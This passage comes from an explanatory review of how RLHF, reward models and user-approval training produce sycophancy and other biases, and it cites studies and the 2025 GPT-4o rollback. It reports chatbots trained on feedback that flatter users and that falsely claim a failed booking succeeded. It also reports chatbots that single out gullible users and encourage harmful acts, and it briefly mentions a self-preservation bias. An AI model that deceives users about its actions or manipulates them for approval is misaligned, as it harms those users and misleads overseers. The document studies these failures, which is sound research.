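Optimising this reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot's feedback became more biased towards work the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, optimisation can either increase or reduce sycophancy, because a reward can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

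*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis from Meta, separates warranted agreement from sycophancy. A language model graded how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

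| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in the first and third sets is therefore a preference for answers that correctly agreed with the user. The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying, because voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even well-founded preferences could cause problems. If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

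### Does the reward gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested their analysis on factual questions. They added a mistaken guess by the user, such as that muscle can turn into fat, or had the user object to a correct answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

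Answers that corrected the user had a higher average reward on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user had a higher one on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar across three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user objected to an answer than when the user only offered a guess.

Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had a higher or lower average reward than answers that didn't, then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because reward gaps measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's.

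In the same study, a publicly available chatbot was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This result is weaker because it covers only one pair of models, and because most of the measured gaps favoured correction, so their signs alone would not suggest an overall rise in sycophancy.

The measured gaps may also partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and reward models may prefer an encouraging tone whether or not the answer is true. Some prompts had no error to correct, including one that asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue. The reward models were also small compared with those companies use, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to commercial chatbots.

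### Sycophancy before RLHF

Many models trained without RLHF are sycophantic, so RLHF can't be the only cause. Sycophancy can also arise in pre-training, or when developers fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers.

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to repeat a user's stated opinions, and did so about as much after various amounts of RLHF. They suggested that models pick this up from online discussions among people with similar views. Wei, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). Agreement with the user's opinion rose by 19.8% when the model grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Fine-tuning the smallest model on instructions, without human preference data, raised agreement by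 26.0%.

The effect of size may arise because larger models are better at working out which listed option matches the user's opinion. But not all models show the effect. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 and reported the results in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Two of the models, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user about 54% of the time, barely more than chance, and larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Some of OpenAI's later fine-tuned models were clearly sycophantic.

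The most direct challenge to the RLHF explanation is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026), which tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at every main stage of training. It measured agreement with users' opinions, willingness to drop a correct answer when the user objects, and "social" sycophancy, such as validating people who ask for advice. The table shows sycophancy scores averaged across the three models.

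| Test | Pretrained | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Objections | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Social | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy on the opinion and social tests came before the models were trained on any preference data. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check rather than answers that raters like.

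These results are strong evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models. They do not contradict Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which a reward can either increase or reduce sycophancy. The analysis also implies that increases late in training will look small if a model already agrees often. At β = 1, an extra point of reward for agreement would raise a model's agreement rate from 50% to 73%, but only from 92% to 97%. In all three model families, preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so the preference data did contain some of the bias that Sharma and colleagues described.

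Part of the dispute is about what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins. One is deferring to a claim included with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The other is giving up a correct answer after an objection such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often.

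Even this second behaviour sometimes began before preference training. In Tülu 3 it was worst after fine-tuning on examples and then declined, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. After training, the models favoured their first answer over the alternatives by a margin 2 to 20 times as large as before training. A wrong suggestion in the question therefore changed fewer answers, even though it moved the models' probabilities at least as much as before. A developer who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had made the models more resistant to users' claims.

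Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when models faced objections, with pretrained models dropping correct answers more often than trained ones. The two studies used very different methods. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, and had another model judge the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used one short objection and measured the probability of each lettered option. Pretrained models often write malformed replies in conversation, so both studies' figures for these models are uncertain.

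Preference training can also add sycophancy when no rater has favoured it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The preferred answers all came from a more sycophantic model and the rejected ones from a less sycophantic model. Training on these pairs could make the chatbot substantially more sycophantic, even though they looked neutral.

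Fine-tuning examples may pass on sycophancy in a similar way, which makes it harder to rule out RLHF as a cause. Many of the examples used to fine-tune Yang and colleagues' three models were written by leading chatbots, which had themselves been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy a small model shows before its own preference training could therefore come from the raters of an earlier, larger model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not test it, because the companies that make those chatbots don't publish their training data.

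## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

Chatbot companies can get feedback more cheaply from their users than from paid raters. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, add heart emojis, ask for a different answer or stop chatting, and a company can turn any of these actions into a reward signal. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward based on thumbs ratings. It withdrew that version within days.

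### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

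The update combined several changes, including the new reward, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Invented numbers can show how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward gives an agreeing answer 0.5 points less than a correction, while the thumbs reward gives it 1 point more. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the agreeing answer scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 points lower than the correction overall. At 40%, it scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10 points higher. With an optimisation pressure (β) of 10 and a base model that agrees 40% of the time, the trained chatbot would agree 2% of the time at the lower weight and 64% at the higher one.

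OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what it released, how the model behaved and what its tests had found. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account describes no test that removed only the thumbs reward, which would have shown directly how much that reward contributed.

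Before release, the new version scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

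OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the user metrics look good. The company also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, letting some volunteers try models early, and announcing even small updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests are probably the most important change, because the testers' complaints had been vague and were therefore easy to overrule when all the metrics looked good.

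### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

A satisfied majority can also hide harm to a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings in rounds until approval stopped rising.

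Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

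Most real users would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users gullible and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when just 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It picked up on cues in the users' background descriptions, and the effect occurred even when those descriptions did not call users gullible.

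Such a small minority can be enough because the chatbot can answer each kind of user differently. Suppose harmful advice raises approval from 40% to 90% among the gullible 2% of users, but lowers it from 60% to 10% among everyone else. Giving harmful advice to everyone would cut average approval from 59.6% to 11.6%. Giving it only to the gullible users would raise the average to 60.6%. A company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement and miss the harm.

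Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.
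- **Filtering.** They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from making one, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gullible, the difference vanished. Extra safety training improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured. The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

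The same problem appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The results are good evidence that training can teach a chatbot to identify and exploit users who reward harm. They don't show how many such users a real chatbot has, although the 2% result means the problem can arise even if there are few.

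### Hearts, replies and return visits

Meta has tested a reward of this kind on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

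| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The chatbot also became clearly less helpful by Meta's own measure. Its tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could reward a warm answer even if it was false.

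The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

A reward for longer conversations has the opposite effect. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on users' behaviour. One version predicted whether the user would keep chatting after an answer, and another predicted whether the user would accept the answer without asking for a new one. The app then used best-of-N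 selection with four answers. The table compares users of each version with users of the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would normally have returned on day 30, a 30.3% increase means about 13% did. The reward that lengthened conversations most increased retention least, so even a company that cares only about retention should be wary of maximising conversation length. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real.

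*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among users of Zo, an earlier social chatbot. People whose conversations with it were very long started fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and people who like long conversations may differ from other users in many ways.

Meta has since tuned character chatbots for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released after the launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. Meta lists preachiness and unnecessary refusals among its main checks on the chatbots' answers, but not sycophancy.

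Chai's study and Meta's tests of character chatbots show that companies can successfully train chatbots to increase engagement. Neither measured whether users were better off or whether the chatbots agreed with them more.

### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on this question with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot either affirmed or disapproved of their actions.

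After the live conversation, people who had received affirmation rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who had received disapproval, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that it came from an AI rather than a person.

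People also rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Many described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Training a chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise, and the ratings would not reveal the problem.

The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people *more* willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral chatbot but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

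Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that had no conversation with an AI. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those in the group without AI. Of the 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

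The best explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. If an adviser always exaggerates the case for a plan by the same amount, a client who knows this can discount the exaggeration and still use the advice. Flattery beyond what the client expects would still mislead. Consistent with this, when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought people's choices together less, though it did not push them apart.

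People also found that version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people preferred an affirming chatbot to one that disapproved of them, but the affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of sycophancy with much more. Both results would make sense if people like roughly the amount of sycophancy they already get. In that case, training on approval would keep chatbots sycophantic but wouldn't make them increasingly so.

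The two studies also differ in what was at stake for the user. People may discount flattery about an investment more easily than flattery about their own part in a quarrel. A study of personal conflicts that included a group without AI could test this.

### How sycophantic are chatbots in 2026?

Sycophancy remains common. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, 11 models affirmed the user in 51% of cases where an online community had judged that person in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of harmful actions that users described, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

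There is little sign that chatbots are steadily becoming less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. The difference between the 2.0 and 3.0 scores was not statistically significant.

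*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, by the science journalist Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. This finding conflicts with Conlon and Schwardmann's result, possibly because the tests differed. A model can become more agreeable about personal matters without giving more one-sided investment advice.

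A model's sycophancy score can also depend on whether researchers test the model through its chat app or through the programming interface that developers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two using the same prompts and found different levels of sycophancy. Most large comparisons use programming interfaces because they are easier to automate, so their scores may not match what people see in the app.

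### The case for user feedback

Despite these problems, user feedback can reveal failures that other tests miss. Before Meta released version 12 of one of its character chatbots, the company tested it on prompts from real users, and its reward model rated the new answers higher than the previous version's answers 70.7% of the time. But when people used version 12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now treat it as a warning sign when the reward model favors a new version more than 65% of the time.

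Users also helped expose the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI's tests had missed it, and the company recognised it only after two days of watching how people used the new version and what they said about it.

Han and colleagues argue more broadly that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people who use the chatbot. Across ten versions of Meta AI, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. This is strong evidence that a company can predict what users will approve of, but it doesn't show that their approval is a good measure of quality.

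Complaints may be more informative than praise. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. On Chai's app, 84.3% of ratings were the maximum four stars, so a top rating gave little information about an answer. Reward models that predicted whether an answer would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect.

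But users also complain about answers that are right. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the chatbot received bad ratings for honestly reporting an error. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. A developer therefore needs to check what a complaint was about before turning it into a penalty.

Companies now describe user feedback as useful but risky. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward because signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples, and they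 describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question. Relying on annotators limits the influence of individual users' reactions, but training still favours engaging answers because Meta's annotators also rank answers by how engaging they are.

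## Which other biases do reward models pass on?

Preference data record which answer a rater chose, but not why. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model can predict raters' choices partly from length. Training then rewards length even when it doesn't improve the answer.

Suppose raters always choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is also longer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that used only length would predict 70% of the choices correctly, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it would score longer answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Length wouldn't improve the predictions of a model that measured accuracy perfectly, but real reward models measure it imperfectly, so length still helps them predict which answer raters will choose. Similarly, a person's gender can help an image classifier identify an activity that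 is unclear in the image.

### A needless keyword

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this with a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", whether or not the question called for it. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time.

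Even so, the keyword appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.21% of the preference pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices then scored answers with the keyword an average of 0.61 points higher than similar answers without it.

Optimising that reward raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. At an optimisation pressure (β) of 10, a lead of 0.61 points would be enough to raise a share of 19% to about 99%. The answers also improved as the keyword spread, so a developer who tracked only quality would have missed the problem.

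Even a weak link between keyword and quality was enough to cause amplification. Best-of-16 raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11% to 33% when those answers were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better. Hahm and colleagues also mixed pairs that carried the link into ordinary preference data, and amplification emerged when these pairs made up just 5% of the total.

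Four reward models from other developers favoured answers without the keyword when the content was similar. Selecting answers with them still made the keyword more common, because the test model's best answers contained it. The bias could also pass through the reward model alone. When two models without the link were trained on the biased reward, their rates rose from 10% to 21% and from 11% to 15%. These smaller increases suggest that much of the effect in the main experiment came from the test model's own answers.

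Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist such errors. The table shows the highest keyword rate during reinforcement learning and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | over 90% |

The two methods that slowed the keyword's spread also lost most of the improvement in quality. Collecting new preference data from the trained model and starting again had a similar drawback. After several rounds, nearly every new answer contained the keyword, so the new pairs no longer favoured it, but by the fifth round quality was also improving more slowly.

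Nine other biases, including sexist claims, brand promotion and a concern for self-preservation, also grew under best-of-N selection. But Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked bias to quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### Length, lists and hedging

Some traits go with quality in ordinary preference data, and length is the best known. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two versions of the correct answer, one short (171 words on average) and one wordy (477). DeBERTa, an older reward model, usually picked the wordy version over the wrong answer but did no better than chance with the short one. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data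 to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalised doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They even scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with a hedge. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain when it should not.

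Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add one trait at a time. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The two figures for lists come from different pairs of answers, so the gap between them doesn't show that the reward models amplified people's preference. On the rewritten pairs, where the list was the main difference, people preferred lists about as often as the reward models did.

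The reward models' biases on jargon and vagueness are more clearly faults. For each trait, the models' preferences differed from those of the majority of human raters on more than half of the rewritten pairs. The human comparison covered only 100 pairs per trait, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Style on public leaderboards

Leaderboards such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collect the same kind of data from the public. A visitor compares two chatbots' answers and votes for one or declares a tie, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. If voters prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers, a company can raise its chatbot's rank by making its answers longer or more heavily formatted.

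Arena's correction, called style control, adds the differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + Σ c<sub>k</sub> d<sub>k</sub>)

Here s is a chatbot's strength, d<sub>k</sub> is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, headings, lists or bold type, and c<sub>k</sub> is how much voters reward that feature. The site estimates the strengths and the style effects together, then ranks chatbots by strength alone. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 points, and 0.30 of that lead comes from A's longer answers. If both chatbots wrote in the same style, A would win about 53% of the time.

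This correction can also take away credit that a chatbot deserves, because an answer may be longer when it includes a useful explanation. Voters don't always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and had at least as much formatting. These pairs are a good test of whether a reward model relies on style, because a model that does will get them wrong.

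Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores also rose or fell slightly with how closely an answer's style resembled that of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. These language models also wrote many of the answers in Arena's public voting data, so reward models trained on those votes may learn to favour familiar phrasing.

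### African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from a standard benchmark, both in the original mainstream English and after software had converted them to African American English. Accuracy at picking the better answer was four percentage points lower on average for the converted versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

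All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer, even when the user had written in African American English. The differences were mostly between 0.4 and 1 standard deviation. But they may partly reflect clumsy conversion into the dialect, since its speakers rated one conversion method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts were mostly tweets and didn't answer a question.

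*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a newer audit, also found effects that vary in direction. It kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, which tended to be higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American English is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower.

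### Political opinions

The main direct test of left–right bias in reward models is *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a language model write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the largest model had the largest gap. The left-leaning bias was strong on climate and energy, but on tax the right-leaning statements scored higher.

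A reward model's political lean may also come from sources other than biased raters. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the little political content they found in the data. The models still leaned left in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Differences in wording between true and false statements explained the lean in one dataset but not in the other three.

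*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores with Americans' answers to 493 opinion questions. The scores best matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education, which a simple left-wing bias would not predict. The method may explain part of this, because it turns a model's scores for the possible answers into shares, so a model that scores them all about equally will resemble whichever group is most divided. The order of the groups, from best to worst match, was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

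### Values from the model underneath

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it further on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the choice of starting model affects the reward model's scores. They had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". This difference appeared even when the same developer had used the same preference data for both.

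The original language models showed the same difference before any preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and tracked the gap. With 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 pairs, and even that many did not bring models built on Alibaba's Qwen into line with them.

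A gap between two reward models shows that raters' choices are not the only source of a reward model's values, though one-word answers are a narrow test and the gap doesn't reveal which model is further from what raters want. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its base model can't be relied on to correct values from other sources, because the base model may have the same ones.

### Raters under strain

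Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress, such as that caused by repeated exposure to disturbing material, could make many raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They are less concerned with passing moods or short-term tiredness.

If f is the share of labels that come from strained raters and δ is the change in how often those raters choose the validating answer, the overall preference for validating answers shifts by f × δ. When f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model would then score validating answers just 0.12 points higher, but at β = 10 a chatbot that used to validate half the time would do so 77% of the time. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift, because it always goes in the same direction.

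These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown such a shift in preference raters. The evidence comes from related jobs, mainly content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain, heavy workloads and little support. Some firms supply both moderators and raters. A company could test the idea by checking whether raters choose validating answers more often as their exposure to distressing prompts grows, controlling for changes in the prompts. Outsiders usually can't run this test because public datasets rarely include raters' work histories.

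### When is a tilt a legitimate preference?

A bias in the reward is a fault only if the chatbot's purpose does not justify it. One way to check is to change only the trait in question and ask people which answer they prefer. The keyword fails this test because the rater disliked it when the content was similar. Lists pass on average, though prose may still suit some questions better.

The right length also depends on the question, so a reward that ignored length completely would sometimes be wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled reward models' errors on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

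In judging dialect bias, the preferences of the dialect's speakers matter most. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Many of these users may therefore want reward models to favour replies in standard English. But that wouldn't justify a reward model being worse at recognising good answers when the text is in African American English.

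Political leanings are harder to judge because people disagree about what would count as neutral. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual training aims of making a chatbot helpful, honest and harmless correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, removing the lean completely could mean giving up part of those aims. This argument is more convincing for harmful stereotypes than for labour unions. Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean on unions, but neither side's position on them is obviously more honest or less harmful.

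Even a legitimate preference can become too strong. If 60% of raters prefer lists, heavy optimisation can put lists in nearly every answer, and the other 40% will rarely get the prose they prefer.

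## Can the training rule add a bias of its own?

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model learns this perfectly. It scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.41 points. If the base model gives each answer half the time, training at an optimisation pressure (β) of 5 multiplies A's odds by 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6. The chatbot then gives answer A 88% of the time. There was no error in the ratings or the reward model, so the shift from 60/40 to 88/12 comes entirely from the training rule.

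### Majorities that become near-unanimous

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that even a perfect reward model would not prevent this kind of distortion. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse," one side's view practically disappears.

Lowering β to 1 restores the 60/40 split only if the base model gave both answers equally often. The table shows how often a chatbot would give the answer that 60% of raters prefer, depending on how often the base model gave it.

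| Base model | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
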